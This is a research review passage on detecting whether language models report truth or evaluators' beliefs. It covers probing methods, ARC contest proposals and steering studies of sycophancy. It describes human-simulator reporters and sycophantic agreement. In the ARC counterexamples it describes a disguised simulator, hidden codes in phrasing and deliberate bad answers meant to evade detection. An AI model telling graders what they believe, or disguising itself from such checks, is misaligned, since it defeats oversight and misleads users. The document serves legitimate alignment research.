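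Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize both the consistency and confidence losses without tracking truth or belief. If we give each question an arbitrary label h of 0 or 1, for example by tossing a coin, a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

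Their second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Such a probe can be made to match any labelling by replacing both p₊ and p₋ with one minus their value wherever the probe disagrees with that labelling. In the earlier example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, which changes the answer to "no" but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use, which treats probabilities near 1 and near 0 alike.

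These theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can reproduce a labelling on new questions only if the activations encode it, so in practice it can't reproduce labels assigned by coin toss. It could still reproduce the evaluator's beliefs, which a capable model is likely to encode.

### What the method found when someone had an opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training finds in practice, using three models, the largest being DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In each experiment, they trained 50 probes from different random starting weights. They also tried two simpler methods that ignore the logic of negation. One finds the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most, and the other sorts those differences into two clusters.

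In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both versions of each question. On Chinchilla, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The two simple methods distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with 100% accuracy.

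Next, they replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her view of the review, which was positive or negative at random. All three methods learned to predict Alice's view and failed to predict whether the review was actually positive or negative. A probe trained on true labels did well in all the experiments, so the activations still encoded the right answer. The three methods also learned Alice's view in an instruction-tuned model, but only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

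Farquhar and colleagues caution that the method may have found something simpler than a feature for Alice's belief. The prompt contains Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", and ends with one of the same two words, so a direction that detects whether the words match would give identical results. The prompt also makes Alice's word the most likely ending, since everyone copies her.

A third experiment avoids both problems by making the model infer Alice's opinion. The task was to say which of two topics a text was about. In the examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the 50 contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. They were mostly right about other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The two simple methods usually found the true topic,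 as did all three methods on the instruction-trained model. This experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than the one with stated opinions, although inferring an opinion is closer to what a human simulator does.

The logic of negation seems to contribute little to the method's success. The simple methods often gave the same answers, and in the original study, taking the direction of greatest variation was 70.1% accurate, against 71.2% for the full method. Most of its success comes from the contrast pairs, which cancel out everything the two versions have in common. The method then finds whichever remaining difference is most prominent in the activations, which can be truth, someone's belief or a stray word.

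### Burns's scheme for choosing between the candidates

Burns had foreseen part of this problem. When he published the method in 2022, he expected that it might find "what a human would say" in a model that knew more than people, and he sketched a way to deal with it. The scheme needs four premises:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, meaning features that respect logic as truth does.
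2. Researchers can find all of them.
3. One of them is the model's own belief.
4. Researchers can pick that one out without labels.

If the only candidates are the model's belief and human belief, one bit of information is enough to identify which is which. Burns guessed that one to three bits of uncertainty would remain, and thought that even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

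**Few features.** Burns argued that a model answering a random question has no reason to work out what, say, Bill Gates would think of it. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because internet text comes from people with many politics, cultures and superstitions, and features for what each group believes would help a model predict that text.

Even a network with few features can have many truth-like directions. Suppose every claim belongs to one of 20 topics, and the network has one activation per topic, which is 1 for true statements on that topic and −1 for false ones. A probe can give each topic a positive or a negative weight and satisfy both losses equally well, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates. These include one that is right about everything and one that is wrong only about vaccines. A network has room for only a limited number of separately computed features, but that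 doesn't limit the candidates in the same way, because the method searches for directions, and combining existing features into new directions takes up no room in the network. The scheme therefore needs some way to tell the features the network uses from arbitrary combinations of them.

**Finding them all.** Burns suggested finding one candidate and then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it. Truth and human belief are strongly correlated, however. In the earlier set of 1,000 statements, the correlation was 0.8. If the search finds belief first, the part of truth that is uncorrelated with it is

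truth − 0.8 × belief.

With both properties coded as 1 or −1, this is ±1.8 on the 100 statements where people are wrong and only ±0.2 on the other 900. Its sign is right on every statement, but a little noise would hide it on most of them. A balanced set would solve this problem, but balancing it requires truth labels, which nobody has.

Another way to search for both features is to train probes from different random starting weights. In the experiment where Alice's opinion was implied, some probes learned the true topic and others learned her answer, as the scheme requires. But when the prompt stated her opinion, the probes consistently predicted that opinion, even though the activations also encoded the right answer.

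Burns and the sceptics described earlier disagree about whether a model has a feature that represents its own beliefs. Even if it has one, a search over sentences would miss any knowledge that the model does not connect to language.

Burns's test uses questions beyond human knowledge, such as which of two newly designed molecules dissolves better in water. On these questions, a feature for human belief should give probabilities near 0.5, while one for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0 or 1. If one candidate feature gives the answer it rates higher an average probability of 52% across such questions and another gives 95%, the second is more likely to represent the model's belief.

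A probe's confidence depends on the size of its weights. A probability of 0.52 corresponds to a score of 0.08, and a probe with weights 50 times larger would turn that into a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98. Researchers therefore have to fix the weights on ordinary questions before they try the hard ones. They also need questions on which people are undecided. Whether a particular untested molecule cures malaria would be a poor choice, because nobody knows the answer but most people would confidently guess that it doesn't.

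One objection is that people are often confident and wrong. Someone watching a hacked camera feed has no doubt that the diamond is there, so both features indicate high confidence on that question. Burns replied that researchers can choose the test questions and leave out any on which people have an opinion. This works if the direction they pick using questions about molecules still represents the model's belief about the vault. It may well not, because truth directions have often changed between subjects and prompts.

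Confidence also doesn't distinguish the model's own view from those of other confident sources. The model may represent what an astrologer, a conspiracy theorist or an all-knowing character in a novel would say about the molecules, and all of them could be confident. Burns considered one such source, a simulated AI that lies. He proposed that a liar has to keep track of its lies, so the cases where the two candidates disagree should be easier to predict from the liar's part of the network.

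Another proposal is to test the candidate features for stricter kinds of consistency, since a model smarter than people should have more coherent beliefs. If a feature assigns probability 0.9 to "A" and 0.9 to "if A, then B", it should assign at least 0.8 to "B". People sometimes fail such tests. But Farquhar and colleagues expect features for other agents' beliefs to satisfy consistency conditions too, and a model that simulates a careful logician will have at least one feature that satisfies them.

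One suggestion, which may be safer than choosing between the features, is to raise an alarm whenever any prominent, consistent feature separates a case from those that are obviously fine. The model's own belief then triggers an alarm when the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, though the human-belief feature triggers a false alarm when the diamond is safe but the camera shows an empty pedestal. As long as the model's belief is among the candidate features, the rule catches every problem reflected in that belief. However, each additional candidate can add false alarms, and with a million candidates almost every case would trigger one.

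### Later label-free methods

Later work has concentrated on removing distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the normalisation in contrast-consistent search already removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the answer word, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The same normalisation can remove other distracting features once researchers know what they are. For instance, they could normalise separately over the reviews Alice likes and those she dislikes, which would cancel her opinion.

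In principle this could also remove the evaluator's belief, because a survey can group the statements by people's verdicts without anyone knowing which are true. But by the same arithmetic as before, if people are right about 90% of the statements, subtracting the average for each verdict also removes most of the truth signal.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, remove a different distraction, the way the model has to express its answer. They distinguish a model's *judgment*, such as that a proposed answer is correct, from its *verdict*, the word it prints. Their method works as follows:

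1. Show the model the same proposed answer with different instructions, for example to reply "Yes" or "No", "A" or "B", or in a full sentence. Add pairs from other tasks in which one question is the negation of the other.
2. Subtract the activations under one instruction from those under another. The content is the same, so the difference comes from the instruction.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences. There were typically about eight, which together form the *expression subspace*.
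4. Take a probe trained under the ordinary "Yes" or "No" instruction and remove the part of its weights that lies in this subspace.

The subspace needs no truth labels, but the probe does have to learn from something. Jang and colleagues trained it on benchmark labels in most experiments and on the model's own verdicts in others. With benchmark labels, it had these AUROCs when the instructions changed in ways that the researchers had not used to find the subspace:

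| Changed instruction | Original probe | After removal | Probe trained on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Negated question about logical entailment | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Negated question about safety | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The most relevant result comes from the probes trained on the model's own verdicts. Jang and colleagues looked at cases where the model contradicted itself, for example by answering "Yes" both when asked whether an answer was correct and when asked whether it was incorrect. The probe could still read the model's original verdict from its activations during the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.953. In some contradictions, therefore, the model's judgment stays the same but its answer fails to express it.

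The study doesn't test whether that judgment follows the truth or human belief, and its method couldn't separate the two. Changing "Yes" to "A" changes neither the facts nor what an evaluator would believe about them, so truth and human belief both cancel out of the paired differences. Neither ends up in the expression subspace, and both can remain in the probe. If the model is a human simulator, a probe trained on its verdicts will detect what the evaluator would believe, and removing the expression subspace will only make it do so more reliably.

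The same method might be more useful with different pairs. Researchers could show the model the same code and test results twice, once with an evaluator who looks only at the results and once with an expert who reads every line. The differences within each pair would reflect the evaluator, and nobody would have to know whether the code works. Removing the directions of those differences from a probe should leave a judgment that depends less on who is evaluating. This is untested, and if the model's verdicts contained only the evaluator's belief, the removal would leave little for the probe to detect.

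### Looking for a model of the human inside the reporter

A human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, so its internals should be useful for predicting people. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest of early 2022, which drew 197 proposals, wanted to use this to recognise one. They suggested three ways:

- Train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations.
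- Measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts human behaviour well.
- Compare its structure with that of a model known to predict people.

The second model must predict something other than the reporter's own answers. The Center suggests using either people's answers in cases where they are unsure, which the training set leaves out, or their estimates of their own uncertainty. The uncertainty estimates separate the two reporters better. People are usually right, so a direct reporter's internals would also help predict their answers. Those internals would help less with uncertainty, because whether the diamond is there reveals little about how blurry the footage looked.

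The test should also use the layers that the reporter shares with the predictor as a baseline. Those layers probably represent people anyway, so researchers should check whether the reporter's own layers predict people's uncertainty better than the shared layers do.

The Center's counterexample is a disguised human simulator. The Center argues that any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to any other task. Training that penalises reporters whose internals help to predict people might produce such a version. An extreme disguise would be indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size a scrambled version came from. Many researchers consider this plausible, but the Center thinks simpler disguises would be enough to defeat these proposals. Suppose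 a human simulator takes 1,000 steps, disguising it adds 500, and direct reporting takes 10,000. Training that favours simple, fast reporters would still select the disguised simulator.

Another group of proposals tries to withhold information that the human simulator needs. A human simulator needs information about what the footage shows, while a direct reporter only needs information about what happened. Entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. The Center replied that the compressor could run the human simulator and store only its conclusions, including its mistakes. This could even be more efficient, because it discards everything that means nothing to a human. The Center is unsure whether this strategy is computationally feasible, since the most direct version would have to consider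 every possible world. It gave these proposals prizes.

Other entries looked for different signs of a direct reporter, and each has its own counterexample:

| Expected sign of a direct reporter | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Its answers differ between two situations with identical footage | A simulator uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit the footage |
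| Its answers help a second AI work out the predictor's state | A reporter hides a code in its phrasing, or in answers that people can't check |
| Its answers change little when the predictor's state changes little | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| It works with only one predictor, whereas a simulator needs only the footage | A simulator checks which predictor it is connected to and gives bad answers with any other |

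The Center imagined these counterexamples and did not test whether ordinary training produces them. They matter most when researchers use a sign as a training target, because training then rewards any reporter that fakes it. They matter less if researchers train the reporter in the usual way and look for a model of the human only afterwards, because nothing has rewarded the reporter for hiding one. Finding one would then be fair evidence of a human simulator, but finding none would be much weaker evidence of a direct reporter.

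## Intervening on one feature and watching the other

To test whether a reporter's answers depend on a model of the human inside it, researchers change the representation of what is true, or of what the evaluator believes, and see which answers change. Finding a model of the human would not show that the answers depend on it.

### The two-way test

The test has four steps:

1. Find a truth direction and a belief direction using a crossed design.
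2. Take cases where the truth and the evaluator's belief differ. In separate conversations, ask the model "Is it true?" and "Would the evaluator believe it?"
3. Push the activations along the truth direction, or erase that direction, and ask both questions again.
4. Do the same with the belief direction.

Each row below is a two-by-two table written on one line, with two interventions and two questions:

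| What the model has | Change truth: "Is it true?" | Change truth: "Would they believe it?" | Change belief: "Is it true?" | Change belief: "Would they believe it?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one for each answer | Changes | Holds | Holds | Changes |
| One blended feature | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Two features, belief drives both answers | Holds | Holds | Changes | Changes |
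| Two features, truth drives both answers | Changes | Changes | Holds | Holds |

The third row fits a human simulator that knows the truth, but it also fits a truth direction that is just noise. To tell them apart, researchers can check whether changing the truth direction alters predictions that depend on the facts, such as what the owner will find in the vault.

Researchers need to test each direction separately. Suppose changing the truth direction alters 60% of the answers about truth and 10% of the answers about the evaluator. The answers about the evaluator may just be harder to shift. If changing the belief direction produces the opposite pattern, that explanation fails. Cognitive scientists call this pair of results a *double dissociation*. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses it as the standard for calling two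 behaviours of a model distinct.

The experimenter erases a direction *u* of length 1 from activations *h* by computing h − (h · u)u, which sets the reading along *u* to zero. Adding a positive or negative multiple of *u* instead raises or lowers the reading, so the experimenter can predict which way the answer should go.

Either method can give misleading results if the directions overlap. If the truth direction *t* and the belief direction *b* have a cosine of 0.6, pushing the activations 2 units along *t* also raises the belief reading by 1.2. The experimenter can avoid this by pushing along (t − 0.6b)/0.8, which is at right angles to *b*. A push of 2.5 units in that direction raises the truth reading by 2 and does not change the belief reading, at least in that layer.

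### Controls

A large enough push in any direction will change a model's answers, so researchers compare the direction being tested with random ones of equal size. One random direction is not enough, because some have sizeable effects by luck. With 19 of them, a useless direction has only a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. Random directions are also a fairly weak control, because activations vary appreciably along only a small share of their dimensions, and most random pushes go where they hardly vary. A direction computed from shuffled labels, or one for an unrelated feature, is a stronger control.

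The experimenter should also check that the model still works. Testing it on unrelated exam questions can reveal a loss of general ability, and counting garbled answers shows whether the intervention was too strong.

Changing a model's truth feature can change its prediction of the evaluator's belief even when the two features are separate, because evaluators partly track the truth. Suppose the evaluator can check 60 of 100 claims, and the experimenter reverses the truth feature for all 100. A model with separate features should change its prediction of the evaluator's verdict on those 60 claims and keep it on the other 40. A model that blends the two into one feature would change its predictions in both groups, so researchers should score the groups separately. Changing the belief feature can also legitimately change the model's view of the truth if the evaluator is an expert whose belief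 is evidence about the facts. Researchers can avoid this second effect by using an evaluator who sees only a hacked camera feed.

None of the published experiments below runs the whole test on truth and an evaluator's belief. The closest ones replace the evaluator with a story character or a user who states an opinion.

### A character's belief against an all-seeing observer's

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories from the BigToM dataset. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with either "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" or "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The four combinations make a crossed design, with labels for what Noor believes and for what an all-seeing observer would believe, which in these stories is the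 truth.

They ran the stories through Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained a linear probe on each *attention head*, a component that moves information from one word to another. These are the accuracies of the best heads, averaged over 100 ways of splitting the data:

| Probe for | All stories | Stories where the character is mistaken | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 97.8% | 97.8% | 50% |
| The character's belief | 78.3% | 76.2% | 50% |
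| Both at once | 79.0% | 75.3% | 25% |

When the character is mistaken, the labels for truth and belief are always opposite, so the first two probes cannot both be using the same score. But the evidence for a direction that encodes the character's belief is weaker than it looks. That belief depends on whether the statement is true and whether the character saw the change, in the same way as the XORs that Marks studied. A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy from those two simpler facts alone. The ten best heads averaged between 76.5% and 78.3%, reliably but only slightly above that.

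Zhu and colleagues then steered the 16 most informative heads while the model answered questions such as whether Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk or almond milk. A model gets credit for "both" only if it answers correctly in both versions of a story:

| Model and push | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
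| Mistral, towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, towards "believed but false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "believed but false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered as if the character knew the facts. Steering along the character-belief direction made no difference, but steering away from the truth did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong truth signal masked the character's belief.

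The last push may partly work by making the model favour whichever option is false, which is the right answer when the character missed the change but not when the character saw it. This could explain almost all of the effect on DeepSeek, because the share of stories with both answers right rose by only one point. Mistral's gain is harder to explain this way, although some of it comes from the grading. In at least three of the 33 answers that steering corrected, the original answer described the character's belief correctly but picked the wrong letter.

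Zhu and colleagues checked general ability with a broad set of exam questions. Mistral scored 57.5% without steering and 57.7% with it. They do not separately report how steering affected answers to "What is in the pitcher?", so half of the two-way test is missing.

The heads were more stable across datasets than the directions. On ToMi, whose stories are written in a very different style, beliefs could be read accurately from largely the same heads as on BigToM, with a correlation of 0.86 between the heads' accuracies on the two datasets, but the directions were only moderately similar. Intervening with the BigToM directions still raised Mistral's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%. On BigToM questions about what a character believes, given the character's actions, the same directions raised accuracy from 22% to 38% when the belief was false but lowered it from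 91% to 73% when it was true.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces step by step how Llama-3-70B-Instruct works out what a character believes, which the probes don't show. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink. For example, Bob fills the first with beer and Carla fills the second with coffee. If neither can see the other, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe is in Carla's container?" is "unknown".

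When the question is about Carla and her own container, the model appears to do the following:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question names Carla and her container, it copies their marks to the end of the prompt and searches for a drink stored with matching marks. This search returns only the drink's position, "second".
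4. It uses the position to fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers call each search a *lookback*. The model puts copies of the same mark in two places. Attention later matches the copies and retrieves whatever is stored beside the earlier one.

Their best evidence comes from copying activations from one run of the model into another. The original run's right answer was "coffee". The second run used a story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the original run. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer in neither run. The activations at those layers must therefore have carried the position of the answer rather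 than the word itself. The result was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, as the lookback account had predicted.

If the story says that Bob can watch Carla, the model uses a third lookback. It forms a mark at that sentence between layers 10 and 23, then uses the mark at later words to retrieve information about Carla between layers 24 and 31. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not tell exactly what information the model retrieves.

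On this account, the model stores pieces of information as it reads and combines them when asked about a character's belief, so it does not need to represent each belief in advance. Researchers who probe for an evaluator's belief before the model is asked about the evaluator may therefore be looking too early, and any belief direction they find at that point may be a by-product.

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 405B. In their main dataset, a character who can't see a container has no belief about its contents rather than a false one, but they report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, where characters do have false beliefs.

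### Why a story character is not the grader

The model reads a story that describes what Noor saw, then answers a question about what she believes. The prompt usually doesn't mention the person who grades the model's answers, so a lookback would have no text about the grader to retrieve. The model would have to rely on what it learned in training about graders in general. A grader may also see everything and still be wrong, like the programmer who reads a function and misses the bug, whereas Noor is wrong only because she missed an event.

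The incentives also differ, because training on human approval rewards a model for giving the answer the grader believes, while nothing rewards it for claiming that the pitcher contains oat milk just because Noor thinks it does. A model could therefore distinguish Noor's beliefs from the facts and still report the grader's beliefs as facts.

To connect the two, a researcher could take the belief direction from stories like Noor's and apply it to the median function. If the direction changes the model's prediction of a tester's verdict, it is not limited to story characters. The researcher could then check whether it also changes the model's answer to "Is this function correct?"

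### Agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones

Studies of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, come closer to the grader's situation because the person whose belief matters also receives the answer. However, the user's belief is usually explicit in the prompt.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones, using simple sums and facts that the model knew. For example, a user might say "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and ask what the model thinks. For each kind of agreement, the paper computes a direction by taking the average activations for responses of that kind and subtracting the average for all other responses.

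In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. This does not have to mean that the model has a separate mechanism for each kind of agreement. Suppose the activations contain +*a* when the model agrees and −*a* when it disagrees, plus +*c* when the claim is true and −*c* when it is false, with *a* and *c* at right angles. If all four combinations are equally common, the two directions are proportional to a + c and a − c, and their cosine is

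(|a|² − |c|²) / (|a|² + |c|²).

This value is 1 when the layer does not encode whether the claim is true, and 0 when it encodes the claim's truth as strongly as agreement. The measured change is therefore what we would expect if the model encodes its agreement early and the claim's truth later. That would still be useful here, because the model would be encoding a claim's truth separately from its own agreement with it.

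The steering results look very selective. These are average changes across the layers of Qwen3-30B, in percentage points:

| Push | Intended behaviour | Most affected other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| More agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Less agreement with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 |

But a single direction for agreement in general could produce the same pattern. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards agreement could therefore only make it agree with more false claims, and steering away from agreement could only make it agree with fewer true ones.

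A harder benchmark avoids this. Without steering, 49.8% of responses agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims. Steering with the direction for agreement with false claims changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behaviour. For the direction for agreement with true claims, the ratio was 2.9. The 2.9 may be the better evidence, because a direction that affected agreement in general would probably have had more effect on agreement with misinformation, which was more common.

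### A direction that changes behaviour without being specific

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that a one-sided test can miss a model's agreement with both sides of a topic. In separate conversations, a user stated each side of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". The model agreed with both sides of seven topics, with an average agreement rate of 93%. It agreed with correct statements of clear facts, such as "the Earth is round", 96% of the time.

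Buchan steered the model with a direction computed as the average activations for disagreement minus those for agreement. This cut agreement on the seven sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with the correct facts by 14%. A test that used only false claims would have shown no harm, since the model already rejected almost all of them. On a subset of the items, this direction produced a gap of 75 points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 7 for a random direction, so it had a real effect, though not on sycophancy alone.

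The damage depended on the prompt. In most of the experiments, the prompt asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. At half the original strength, the same steering cut agreement with correct facts by 3% under that prompt and by 30% under a neutral one. On the sycophantic topics, the neutral prompt reduced agreement to 5% without steering.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that researchers can steer the two kinds of agreement independently, while Buchan's direction affects both. Their designs explain much of the difference:

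| | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Buchan |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One kind of agreement against everything else | All disagreement against all agreement |
| Where they read it | After the model's response | Just before the response |
| Layers | All, with the clearest separation around layer 25 | Layer 8 |
| Claims | Facts the model knows | About half opinions, half facts |

In terms of *a* and *c*, Buchan's direction is −2a on a balanced set. It contains no information about whether the claim is true, so there is no reason to expect an intervention along it to leave true claims unaffected. Layer 8 may also have been too early for the distinction to appear, although he found the same lack of specificity at layer 16.

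Buchan found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement lay in different regions of the space and were more separated than random halves of the same data. His steering direction overlapped about equally with both regions. He takes this as an example of a distinction that researchers can read from a model but cannot use to control it, at least with this method. The regions may also differ because one set is mostly about pets, drinks and seasons and the other is about scientific facts. The comparison with random halves does not rule this out.

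### Truth and deference

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* has the experiment closest to the two-way test. In it, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked models questions from TruthfulQA, challenged their answers with replies such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and measured how often a model gave up a correct answer.

Pushing Gemma-3-4B along a truth direction from earlier research made both its first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in. Pushing it against a sycophancy direction made it give in less and barely affected the accuracy of its first answers. This looks like a double dissociation between answering accurately and standing by an answer.

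The effect on Gemma is small, however. These are the rates at which the two models gave up correct answers:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Against the sycophancy direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If that is its size, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama's number fell much more, from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, but steering along a random direction also lowered it, to 38 of 89. The comparison with the truth direction used Gemma, where steering had the weaker effect.

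It is also unclear what the sycophancy direction represents. Genadi and colleagues found that the most informative heads attend mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. These heads may respond to disagreement without encoding anything about what the user believes.

Whether two kinds of deference share a representation can also depend on the model. Baez and colleagues compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. They trained a probe to detect each kind and tested it on the other:

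| Probe trained on → tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering results were consistent with the probe results. The steering directions for opinions and facts had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed how often the model gave in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while steering with the fact direction changed it by only 19. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic and length but acknowledge that other differences between the datasets may remain. Even so, a finding that one model represents truth and the evaluator's belief separately would be weak evidence that another model does.

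### Two classifiers that behave alike

So far, the researcher has known the label of each case. Marks, who ran the XOR experiments, has posed a harder problem. Two classifiers give the same output on every input the researcher has, but only one works as intended. The researcher can look inside them and must decide which will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs. In the version closest to the vault example, one classifier outputs what is true and the other outputs what smart people think is true.

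In the hard version of the problem, the researcher has no inputs, even unlabelled ones, on which the truth differs from what a human evaluator would believe. The relaxed version allows such inputs without labels, as in the measurement-tampering datasets.

Marks and his coworkers developed a method called SHIFT for a simple case of the hard version. They trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M to identify profession from short biographies in which all the professors were male and all the nurses were female. On a balanced set, where gender and profession varied independently, the classifier's predictions matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62% of the time.

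SHIFT corrects the classifier without using the balanced set:

1. Train *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few units from a large dictionary. Each unit ideally stands for one recognisable feature.
2. Find the units that most affect the classifier's output on the ambiguous biographies. There were 67.
3. Have a person look at the text that activates each unit most strongly and decide what it represents. About 55 had to do with gender.
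4. Switch off the units that are irrelevant to the task.

Turning off the gender units raised accuracy for profession on the balanced set from 62% to 89%. Retraining the final layer on the same ambiguous biographies raised it to 93%, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

One objection is that the labels for the units may depend on data that isn't allowed in the hard version. The researchers interpreted the units using general text, which includes male nurses and female professors. Seeing a unit respond to "she" in all sorts of sentences makes it easy to label. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies would probably have been enough, because some units respond only to female pronouns. He conceded that this would not strictly rule out a unit that responds only to female pronouns referring to nurses, but he thought that hypothesis far-fetched.

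The reply is much less reassuring when the two features are truth and human belief. "True" and "true according to smart people" are both natural features, and they would respond to the same statements when people are right. Marks himself expects the third step to fail completely here, because telling the two features apart would be as hard as telling the two classifiers apart.

He suggests identifying a feature by what the network computes it from and what it affects, instead of by the text that activates it. For example, it would be a warning sign if a classifier used a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide what to answer, not just how to phrase it. Interventions can provide some of this information without truth labels by showing whether a feature affects the model's predictions about the viewer or about the vault.
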